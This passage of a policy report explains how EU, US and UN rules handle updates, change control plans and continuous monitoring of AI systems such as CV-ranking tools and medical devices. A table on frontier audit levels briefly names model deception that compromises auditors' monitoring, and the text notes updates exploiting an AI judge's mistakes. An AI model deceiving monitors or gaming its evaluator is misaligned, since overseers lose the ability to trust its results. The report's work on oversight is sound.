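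Comparing each update with the last assessed version is a good remedy, but it does not by itself stop the decline. Each reassessment resets the starting point, so the tool's score can still slip from 0.80 to 0.78 without triggering a third reassessment. An assessor who reassesses the tool at 0.80 needs to consider that score as well as the latest fall, and preferably the original 0.86 too. A fixed minimum of 0.80 alongside the trigger would have caught the seventh update.

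The comparison also requires better measurements than many vendors are likely to have. Suppose the tool selects 50% of 1,000 men and 43% of 1,000 women. The impact ratio is 0.86, but its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 0.04. A different group of applicants could easily move the ratio by more than the vendor's trigger even if the tool stayed the same. The vendor can remove much of this noise by running both versions on the same CVs, which requires either the assessed version or a record of how it ranked them. A supplier may have withdrawn the old model by then, so the vendor should save those rankings at the time of the assessment.

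US medical-device regulators already recommend this kind of comparison. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) covers devices sold under a 510(k), a submission showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A manufacturer may make several changes without a new submission, but each time it should compare the device with the version in its most recently cleared 510(k). If the changes together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it should submit a new 510(k). Otherwise it documents the change and its reasons.

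If a manufacturer decides that a change needs no submission but its routine tests then produce unexpected results, the FDA also expects it to reconsider. Even a change meant to make a device significantly safer will probably require a new submission. The 2017 document does not cover software changes, which have their own guidance, but FDA slides state in general terms the rule about comparing a device with its last cleared version.

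The AI Act does not mention cumulative change. But its definition of "substantial modification" refers to the initial conformity assessment and the purpose it covered, which suggests that providers should compare a changed system with the one originally assessed. Comparing each version only with the previous one would be hard to reconcile with that wording.

CERRE suggests reviewing periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial change, but warns that this would add to companies' compliance costs. A yearly review would be simpler to administer than the FDA's method, though a substantial change could go undetected for months. For a vendor that has kept its earlier results and already tests every update, comparing the new results with the earlier ones each time should take little extra work.

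### Triggers in other laws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, has almost the same trigger for a new assessment as the AI Act. A change after release is substantial if it affects compliance with the law's essential requirements or modifies the purpose that the assessment covered. The Commission's draft guidance listed factors to consider for a software update, such as whether it introduces new ways to attack the product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks.

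The European Commission published its final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. According to its announcement, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the guidance is non-binding, includes 67 practical examples and covers substantial modification, among other subjects. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for hiring tools take effect.

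Providers of AI systems can learn from the guidance's approach to software updates, but they cannot simply adopt its conclusions. A new language model might make a product rank women lower without changing how secure it is. That change could be routine under the Cyber Resilience Act but substantial under the AI Act. The reverse could be true of a security patch that altered the product's exposure to attack but not its rankings.

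A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use the computing power used for the modification as a sign of such a change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) gives the threshold as one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If training the original took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a modifier would reach the threshold at 10<sup>24</sup>.

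This threshold is much easier to apply than a test of whether a change affects compliance, because engineers can usually calculate how much computing they have used. But it is a poor guide to whether a system's behaviour has changed. Rewriting a chatbot's standing instructions can change its behaviour without any training. Kaplan changed the behaviour of small models by training them further on medical advice, which almost certainly took a tiny fraction of the original computing power.

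The threshold helps determine who has the duties of a *model* provider, which include documenting the model. This is a separate legal question from whether a *system* must be assessed. A company that lightly adjusts a model and sells it as a hiring tool stays far below the threshold, but it is still the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required impact assessments of high-risk systems, including after a substantial modification, but the state replaced the law before its main duties began. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. It eliminates the impact assessments and the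 duty to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to Morrison Foerster (2026).

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Employers in Colorado will then have no state duty to carry out an impact assessment of a hiring tool, so they will not have to repeat one when they change the tool's model.

### The missing guidelines

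*Article 96* of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to write guidelines explaining what counts as a substantial modification. It sets no deadline for these guidelines, although the July 2026 amendment set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on the overlap between the AI Act and product law.

MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported that the Commission planned to develop several sets of guidelines in 2026, and the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists substantial modification among the planned subjects. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published even a draft on that subject. The related guidelines on which systems are high-risk were also late. They were due in February, but the draft came out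 on 19 May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

Schnurr recommends that the guidelines include lists of changes that do and do not require a new assessment, as the EU's existing guidance on medical-device software does. He would sort changes by where they occur: in the model, in the system around it, in its safeguards, or in the arrangements for human oversight. This would help engineers notice that a loosened filter or a new tool can matter as much as a new model.

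He also argues that the definition should generally exclude routine updates, so that the prospect of a new assessment does not discourage companies from improving their systems. CERRE's members include companies that would benefit from this approach, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the project. The argument is still sound for many updates, since applicants remain exposed to a known bias if a vendor delays correcting it to avoid paperwork. It is weaker when a provider replaces the whole model, because the provider often cannot know whether the update is routine until it has tested the new model.

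Until the Commission publishes its guidelines, providers have to decide for themselves which changes require a new assessment. The duties for hiring tools begin on 2 December 2027, so a vendor now deciding which future changes to describe in its first assessment may have to finish that assessment without knowing how specific the Commission expects the descriptions to be.

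## Changes approved before they are made

US medical-device makers get much more detailed instructions for describing future changes than the AI Act gives vendors of hiring tools. Under the US system, an assessor reviews and approves a limited set of future changes, and the method for testing them, before anyone makes them. Later updates need no new review if they stay within the agreed limits and pass the agreed tests.

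The assessor may never see the updated system, so the limits and tests have to be good. Good ones let the maker correct a fault as soon as it has a better version, but if they are too loose, the approval will cover updates that the assessor would have rejected.

### The FDA's change control plans

A manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says that the FDA proposed an alternative in 2019 and Congress authorised it in 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make any change consistent with the plan without a new submission. FDA officials explained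 in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that the law covers all kinds of devices, not just those with AI, and that plans are optional.

The FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It recommends a plan with the same three parts as the December 2024 edition, which explains each part at length.

In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make. The list should be short, and each change must be specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether all hospitals will get the same version.

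The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The manufacturer must set the pass mark in advance and keep the test data separate from the training data. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, to guard against small declines that add up to a large one.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests will keep the device safe. The manufacturer also describes how the changes affect each other and what happens if all of them are made. Two changes that are harmless separately could cause harm together, for example if one makes an alarm less sensitive and the other extends it to sicker patients.

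The law requires every change in a plan to stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA generally also expects it to stay within the listed conditions and patients. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software helps primary-care providers assess photographs of skin lesions, and its plan lets the manufacturer add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer could not use the plan to switch to heat-sensing cameras, which the plan does not mention, or to release a version for patients to use themselves, which would bring new risks.

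The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for the automatic changes. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing adaptive medical AI, devices on the market are generally locked, meaning they do not change until the manufacturer releases an update.

### When an update fails its tests

If a change fails a test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the protocol should commit the manufacturer to recording the failure and leaving the change out. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds the failure was unrelated to the plan, for instance because someone loaded the wrong images.

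If the manufacturer releases the update anyway, it has departed from the plan, and the device will generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law. The FDA can then seek to have the device seized or ask a court to stop its sale. A manufacturer can also depart from the plan by changing how it tests an update. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings has to use a different reference standard (the benchmark for correct answers) from the one in its protocol. The update needs a new submission even though it is on the approved list.

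Any fixed test is less reliable if a manufacturer can attempt it repeatedly. Suppose a version that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tests ten such versions, each on fresh data, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. A reviewer should therefore ask how many versions the manufacturer may test and whether it must report the failures.

### A device retrained for new scanners

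The FDA also describes software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves likely cases up the radiologist's queue. Its manufacturer wants to retrain the model and make it work with more X-ray machines. The FDA's example uses letters as placeholders for the performance figures, which a real plan must give as numbers.

Suppose the original device finds 90% of misplaced tubes (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 85% of X-rays in which the tube is in the right place (its specificity). The plan allows the manufacturer to add any machine with a stated minimum image resolution, on three conditions:

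- On the new machine, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must be at least 85%.
- The lower end of the interval for specificity must be at least 80%.
- On the original machines, sensitivity must be no more than 2 percentage points below that of the original device, measured on the same X-rays.

Four updates might then turn out as follows.

| Update | Test result | What the manufacturer may do |
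|---|---|---|
| Retrained for machine A | Finds 356 of 400 misplaced tubes (89%) and meets the other conditions | Release it |
| Retrained for machine B | Finds 332 of 400 (83%) | Record the failure and keep the old version |
| Retrained for machine C | Finds 90% on machine C but only 86% on the original machines | Record the failure and keep the old version |
| Retrained to detect collapsed lungs as well | As accurate for collapsed lungs as for feeding tubes | Make a new submission |

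The first update passes because its confidence interval starts at about 86%. If the manufacturer had tested the update on only 100 misplaced tubes and it had found 89 of them, the interval would have started at about 83%, and the update would have failed. This kind of limit gives manufacturers a reason to run large tests.

The update for machine C would make the device work better for new customers but worse for hospitals that already use it. The manufacturer could release it for machine C alone if its plan allowed different versions at different sites. The last update is the FDA's example of a change outside the plan. It would be outside the plan even if it were accurate, because the FDA has never reviewed the device for that task.

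The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has updated it under a plan approved in advance. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version, within a set margin, in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets.

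Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has an approved plan for changes, the new device must be compared with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one the manufacturer later updated under the plan. Otherwise, other companies' products could be judged against updates that no reviewer had examined.

### How many devices have a plan

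The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, but most have no change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025.

Other researchers have found more plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025.

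These counts are hard to reconcile, because the 28 plans from 2024 and the 22 radiology plans from 2025 already total 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. One likely reason is poor records. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's database and the device's own public summary disagreed, and the researchers had to settle each case by hand. Even by the highest count, about five out of six devices have no plan.

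Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues consider the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect as yet unidentified barriers. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had got plans authorised, so inexperience is probably not the main obstacle. Some manufacturers may not intend to change their devices much, and others may not want to risk a longer review. If the FDA finds problems in a plan that the manufacturer cannot resolve, it may authorise the device only after the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

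Most of the changes in the radiology plans involve retraining on new data, making the device work with more equipment, or improving the algorithm. But *Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that the public summary for Clarius OB AI, which measures a fetus in ultrasound images, lists four planned changes, including one to the model's architecture. A plan can therefore cover replacing much of a model if the task stays the same and the manufacturer can test the result.

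### What the public can learn from a plan

The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. Dabek and colleagues checked for four elements and found all four in 72% of cases.

| Element | Share of the 43 plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
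| Impact assessment | 72% |

These figures measure whether a summary mentions an element, but not how useful the description is. The radiology researchers used a stricter measure, an eight-point scale for completeness, on which scores ranged from 0 to 8 and averaged 5. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of the device's performance or stated how far performance would have to drift before the manufacturer retrained the model.

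The full plans may contain these details, since manufacturers can leave trade secrets out of the public version. But a hospital choosing between two devices cannot find out whether each manufacturer would act after a 2-point fall in sensitivity or wait for a 10-point fall.

Users may also miss an update. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% used messages in the device's interface, and 30% used direct contact with users. More than half used at least two methods. A radiologist who has used a device for years is unlikely to reread its instructions, so if the manufacturer relies on those alone, the radiologist may trust the device as much as before the update.

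### Planned changes under the AI Act

The AI Act has a much shorter rule, in Article 43(4). Changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The system then needs no new assessment when it changes as planned.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be, and describes the FDA's plans as the most developed model for providers to follow. A provider that used the FDA's format would at least have stated its limits and tests before knowing the results, which should make the description more convincing to a regulator.

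It is less clear whether Article 43(4) covers ordinary retraining. Recital 128, in the European Commission's text, describes systems that continue to learn as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This description fits a face-recognition system that updates itself with every new employee, but not a hiring tool that engineers retrain every three months and check before each release.

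The vendor of that tool could still argue that no new assessment was necessary if it had described its quarterly retraining in advance, including the type of data, the tests and the limits. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment, and this exclusion is not limited to systems that learn by themselves.

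The vendor's reading seems more plausible, because otherwise a system that changes without anyone checking it would have more freedom than one whose engineers test every version. A regulator might object that this reading makes the special rule for learning systems pointless, but the rule may be there to remove doubt about the hardest case.

The more important difference from the US system is who approves the plan. An FDA reviewer can object that a test is too easy or that a planned change is too broad. Under the AI Act, the vendor of a hiring tool both writes the plan and decides whether it is good enough. Only providers that use a notified body would have an outsider review the plan before they rely on it.

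European medical-device law has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification", according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. It handles changes mainly through notified bodies and manufacturers' quality systems. A manufacturer with a change plan approved in the United States could therefore still need its notified body's agreement to make an update covered by that plan in Europe. The rules may become more alike. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for regulators that want to introduce change control plans.

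### Software updates for vehicles

Vehicle regulators approve the manufacturer's process for making updates instead of a list of future changes. UN Regulation No. 156, adopted in 2020, applies in the EU, Japan and other places that have adopted it. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system before an authority can approve its vehicles under the regulation. The certificate is valid for at most three years.

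The manufacturer must keep a record of each update's purpose, the vehicle systems it may affect, and whether any of those systems have type approval, the legal approval that covers all vehicles of the same design. It must also record whether the update affects compliance with the requirements for those systems. Before the update reaches any cars, the manufacturer must confirm that it has passed its tests and that the cars can install it safely and securely. The authority can ask to see these records.

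Suppose a manufacturer retrains the camera software that triggers a car's emergency brakes. If the new version could change how the brakes perform in their approval tests, the manufacturer must submit the update to the approval authority. If an update only changes the colours on the navigation screen, the manufacturer can release it once the records are complete.

As with ISO/IEC 42001, the manufacturer first judges whether a change matters. But the vehicle rules make that judgement much easier to check, because the manufacturer must record it in writing for each update. The manufacturer can also assign an identification number to the software relevant to an approval, and must change the number when an update affects the approval. An inspector can then use the number to compare the software in a particular car with the approved version.

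The regulation also requires that the car be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if a wireless update fails or stops halfway.

UN Regulation No. 157 builds on the same process for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer the car without the driver's help. A manufacturer that wants to be able to update such a system must show that its update process complies with Regulation No. 156.

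### Extending advance approval to general-purpose models

Suppliers of language models release new versions so often that a full review of each one may be impractical. If companies that build on these models could agree on the tests in advance, they could adopt a new version as soon as it passed. The assessor would need to know only what the next model must be able to do, not how it works.

The FDA is considering this approach for medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's paper covers updates by the device's manufacturer, updates by the outside developer of the underlying model, and models that keep evolving. The possible responses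 to these changes range from a note in the manufacturer's own records to FDA authorisation before the change, and include change control plans.

The main objection is that general-purpose models have too many possible uses and changes to list. An FDA plan works because it covers a few specific changes to a device with a defined purpose. A device built on a language model may accept almost any question and perform several tasks. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists the parts that could change, including the model, its prompts, its safeguards, the way it retrieves information and the user interface. With six such parts, a manufacturer might change any of 63 combinations, not counting the ways of changing each part.

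A new model may also have abilities that nobody planned, as one of the FDA's examples shows. A manufacturer retrains software that warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new version can also predict instability. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability. A new general-purpose model could have many unplanned abilities, and people would use them whether or not the developer advertised them.

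An alternative to listing every change in advance is to repeat a broad set of tests after each one. The FDA's discussion paper suggests that manufacturers could re-benchmark modified devices, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). Manufacturers would not need to predict what will change, since the same tests apply whether they replace the model or rewrite a prompt. But someone would still have to predict which uses the tests should cover. A chatbot that passes 500 questions about heart disease may still give worse advice about pregnancy than its predecessor did.

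Testing so many answers takes a lot of expert time, so manufacturers may want another language model to grade them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* warns that if a manufacturer uses the same AI judge to choose the best update and then to approve it, the update may have succeeded only because of the judge's mistakes. The FDA's guidance on plans sets no minimum standard for such judges. The paper proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change selected by an AI judge, though it acknowledges that its proposals still need testing and that many of its sources are preprints.

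Another reply is to make the permitted scope depend on risk. The FDA's paper considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using both to assess risk. A regulator could accept a broad plan for an app that explains medical terms, but only a narrow one, or none, for an agent that orders treatment.

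These replies work for products that limit what people can do with the model, but not for the model itself. The vendor of a CV-ranking tool that plans to replace its language model could promise to test every candidate model on the same 5,000 CVs. It could require an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for each large group, with at most a small fall from the version it last assessed. Whether the new model was also better at chemistry would not matter much, because recruiters could only use the tool to rank CVs. The model's developer has no such boundary, since its customers may use the model for chemistry, hiring or medical advice. It could promise to follow a testing process, as vehicle manufacturers do, but approval of that process would give much less assurance about any particular use.

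Even the vendor's plan would work only if the supplier gave enough notice for the vendor to test the new model before customers used it. The vendor also needs to know what to do if every available replacement fails. An FDA reviewer would probably ask about both points when reviewing a hospital chatbot.

The FDA has not yet decided how to answer them. Its paper also raises the idea of master files for foundation models, which could let a model's developer give the FDA confidential information for device makers to refer to in their own submissions. Lenz notes that the ideas for controls after release may require new legal powers. The agency has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) warns that formal policy could take several months or years. For now, manufacturers that want to change the language model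 in a device must use guidance written mainly for models they train themselves.

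## Monitoring after release and continuous auditing

A change plan can stop a bad update before its release, but someone has to keep measuring the system in use to learn how an approved update performs on patients or job applicants who were not in the tests. The term "continuous monitoring" covers several arrangements, which differ in who sees the results and what must happen when the results are bad.

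The provider can monitor its own system, as Instacart did. Outsiders can test it repeatedly, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and their co-authors did with hourly queries. A certifier can also tie a certificate's status to results as they arrive, so that a bad result can suspend the certificate before the next audit.

| Arrangement | Who sees the data | What an alarm requires |
|---|---|---|
| The provider monitors its own system | The provider, with whatever its customers send it | Under the AI Act, a correction if the system no longer complies, and sometimes a report to the authorities |
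| An outsider tests the system repeatedly | The outsider, and anyone it chooses to tell | Nothing, unless a contract, certificate or law attaches a consequence |
| A certificate depends on incoming results | The provider and the certifier | A review, suspension or withdrawal, according to the scheme's rules |

Independent tests by outsiders may have no effect. Chauvin and colleagues detected changes, for example, but no hosting company was obliged to respond. The quarterly tests behind an AIUC-1 certificate have more force because the holder needs them to keep the certificate valid.

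### The provider's duties under the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and judge whether it still complies. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. In Schnurr's hospital example, this should lead the vendor of the ward alarm to look at the risk scores it receives from another vendor's software.

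The provider writes a monitoring plan as part of the system's technical documentation and chooses most of what to measure. Two vendors of hiring tools could therefore both comply even if one checks selection rates every week and the other reads customer complaints every quarter.

Much of the data belongs to deployers. Under Article 26, an employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool must monitor it according to the vendor's instructions, inform the vendor where relevant, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It does not have to send the vendor every record. A vendor that wants to know how many women reached the shortlist should therefore use its contract to request those figures more than once a year, because an employer may delete its logs after six months.

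What the provider must do about a bad result depends on how serious it is:

- If the provider has reason to think the system no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers.
- If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes at once and inform the market surveillance authority.
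- If there has been a serious incident, Article 73 requires a report to that authority, normally within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Deployers have matching duties. An employer that has reason to think its tool presents such a risk must tell the vendor and the authority, and stop using the tool. If the employer identifies a serious incident, it must tell the vendor first and then the authority.

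A "serious incident" includes a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. But the rule suits accidents better than gradual decline. If a tool's impact ratio for women falls from 0.86 to 0.70 over a year, the incident has no clear date, and a rejected applicant knows only about her own case. The vendor has to find the pattern in its data and then decide whether it amounts to a breach.

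A provider that finds a serious fault will want to fix it at once, which could destroy the evidence. Article 73 of the EU AI Act bars the provider from investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it has first told the authorities. A careful provider would save a copy of the faulty version and its settings before installing a fix, but it may not be able to if a supplier runs the model.

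### Whether the certifier hears about a problem

When a certified system presents a risk, Article 20 requires the provider to tell the notified body that issued the certificate, but this duty does not cover every case of non-compliance. For example, if the system's accuracy falls below the level in its documentation and the provider concludes that nobody is in danger, the provider must correct the system and tell its customers, but Article 20 does not require it to tell the notified body.

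The separate duty to report changes may not fill this gap, because it covers changes to the system, and accuracy can fall when the people or conditions around the system change. The notified body may still learn of the decline at its next periodic audit, since the provider's quality management system must include its monitoring procedures. An auditor who also asks for the monitoring results would probably find the decline.

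The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties along with the other rules for high-risk systems. It also extended the rules on periodic audits to most regulated products, so more notified bodies will have reason to examine how providers monitor their AI. Hiring tools still have no notified body, so outsiders will see their vendors' monitoring results only if the vendor reports them to the authorities, the authorities request them, or a contract with a customer provides for it.

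### ETSI's continuous audit

A vendor that collects data every day could also check it against the legal requirements every day. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), published by ETSI, one of the EU's three official standards bodies, sets out a method for doing so. ETSI (2026) announced the method as support for the AI Act's monitoring duties. The Act does not require anyone to use the method, though ETSI expects future European standards to call for continuous assessment.

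For a CV-ranking tool, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The vendor lists every requirement that applies to the tool. If they conflict, the law outranks technical standards, which outrank company policy.
2. It turns each requirement into something a computer can measure. "Avoid unwanted bias" might become "an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for women, calculated every week". The vendor must justify the threshold and document how much the measurement varies by chance.
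3. Stakeholders review and approve the resulting document, the "operationalisation specification", which software can read directly as its settings.
4. The software collects evidence, such as logs and samples of data, and calculates the measures.
5. It compares the results with the thresholds and records any violations.
6. It issues a report with the tool's current status and links to the evidence.
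7. The vendor fixes any problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the fix worked.

Steps 4 to 7 repeat. A new round can start on a schedule, after an update, or in response to a warning sign such as a sudden change in the applicants' data. One of the two worked examples in ETSI's annex covers drift in a demand forecasting system, a problem similar to Instacart's.

Stakeholders approve the specification once, and again only when there are significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements. ETSI's list of definitions does not include "significant". Replacing the language model would surely count, but a vendor could reasonably argue either way about a rewritten prompt. Misjudging whether a change is significant does less damage here than under the AI Act's test for substantial modification, because the automatic measurements continue whether or not stakeholders approve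 the specification again.

The vendor can review the reports itself and record that the tool complies, give them to an outside assessor, or let a certification body connect its own software to the stream of evidence. The last option results in what ETSI calls a "living certificate", which the certification body could renew or revoke automatically. The vendor is liable for supplying the evidence and for its integrity, and the certification body is liable for applying the scheme's decision rules correctly.

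Even in this last arrangement, the provider runs the measurements. If a vendor's logging software dropped some applicants the tool rejected, the selection rates would look better than they were, and the certification body would keep receiving wrong figures. Making the vendor liable for the error helps only if someone discovers it. A certification body could reduce this risk by sending its own test CVs.

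Auditing a tool built on a rented model also requires evidence from the model's supplier. ETSI's method lets the vendor's software query the supplier's assessment results, so a problem with the language model would show up in the hiring tool's status. The supplier would have to offer this connection. Abraham and Bucknall could not find a provider that lets customers verify even which model is handling their requests, so vendors may wait some time for it.

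### The judgement behind the measurements

Australia's financial regulator, APRA, reviewed how large banks, insurers and pension trustees were adopting AI, and reported that few had continuous checks that could detect problems, such as drift or bias, in time. Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, agrees with the criticism but disputes the conclusion some draw from it, that continuous checks can replace audits. Someone still has to decide, on a particular day, whether the measures and thresholds are the right ones, because the software only applies those it is given. In ETSI's method, that decision is the approval of the specification.

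Shea Brown founded BABL AI, a company that sells the independent audits the article recommends, but the argument is still supported by an old dispute over COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Vadlamani and colleagues recall that the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias because its false positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same risk for every group. Weekly checks could have found a violation in the false positive rates all year and none in calibration, and checking more often would not have settled which measure the courts should care about.

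Brown goes beyond ETSI's text in two places. He wants reviewers to repeat the initial review regularly and after material changes, and attributes this to ETSI, but ETSI calls for a new approval only after significant changes. Regular reviews are still a good idea, because a threshold can become unsuitable even if the tool doesn't change, for instance if an employer starts to receive many more applications from abroad. Brown also treats the outside auditor as responsible for verifying the specification, whereas ETSI lets the auditor "verify or formally accept" it, and formal acceptance could involve a much less thorough check.

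The review may also be needed more often than Brown expects. He describes it as taking weeks and covering something more stable than the AI system. But if every new model requires another approval, a vendor whose supplier replaces models every few months will need reviews almost as often as it would need repeat audits. The review would save money mainly when the same measures suit each new model and the reviewer only has to confirm this.

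### How much an auditor can see

The confidence an outside check deserves also depends on the auditor's access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. A higher level means that the auditor has better grounds for the conclusion, not that the company is safer. An auditor could conclude at a high level that a company's safeguards are poor.

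| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What could still escape the auditor | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system through its ordinary interface, and a few internal documents | A gap between the documents and actual practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months or longer | Some of the model's internals, decision records and interviews with staff | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample | $1 million or more |
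| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data and internal processes, with extensive live monitoring | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The cost figures are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the first level achievable and expected the second to be ready by the middle of the year. They considered the other two not yet feasible, but thought the third might become possible in early 2027 if developers and funders invested soon. Some of the paper's dozens of contributors come from organisations that assess AI systems, so they too have an interest in more auditing.

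In a related pilot, the open-source group OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test a system that lets an evaluator and a developer work together while protecting each side's confidential material. It worked with specialised secure hardware, but the tests covered only small systems that were not in production, which suggests the technology still needed much development.

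At the second level, auditors check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed. This would remove one of the main doubts about the audits that Facchini repeated, where an outsider could not tell which model had answered. The company could still change its prompts or filters the next day, so auditors also need a way to keep their findings up to date.

Brundage and colleagues would check each part of a company's AI work more or less often depending on how fast it changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, a new release or an incident would each prompt a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour, its settings and how people use it, since these can change at any time. For example, a company might pay experts to interview its safety staff every year but use software to compare filter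 settings every day. The frequency should also depend on the risk from a wrong finding, since a control that rarely changes but prevents a disaster may need checking more than once a year.

### Certificates that change status

These checks would support what Brundage and colleagues call "live certification". Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. It would also list the changes serious enough to require a new evaluation. If one of these changes occurred, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change.

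A certificate that listed Claude Fable 5's safety settings could have been flagged in summer 2026, when the model returned with a new safety filter and its settings no longer matched the list. Customers would then have known that the old findings were in doubt, even though the model's weights were the same.

A certifier must first decide which changes matter. Financial auditors have working rules for how large an error must be to affect their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues say that AI auditors have not agreed on equivalent rules, including how much a model's capabilities must change before it needs recertification. They warn auditors against overreacting to changes, but a certifier that reacts too little will leave outdated certificates in force. ETSI leaves a similar judgment to whoever decides whether a change is "significant".

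*Continuous Certification of Non-Functional Properties Across System Changes*, by Anisetti, Ardagna and Bena, sets out explicit rules for simpler software. Each certificate is valid, suspended, superseded or revoked. The scheme suspends a certificate as soon as it detects a change, and the type of change then determines how much of the certification work to repeat.

| What changed, for example | What the certifier does |
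|---|---|
| A minor code change in a non-critical component | Nothing more |
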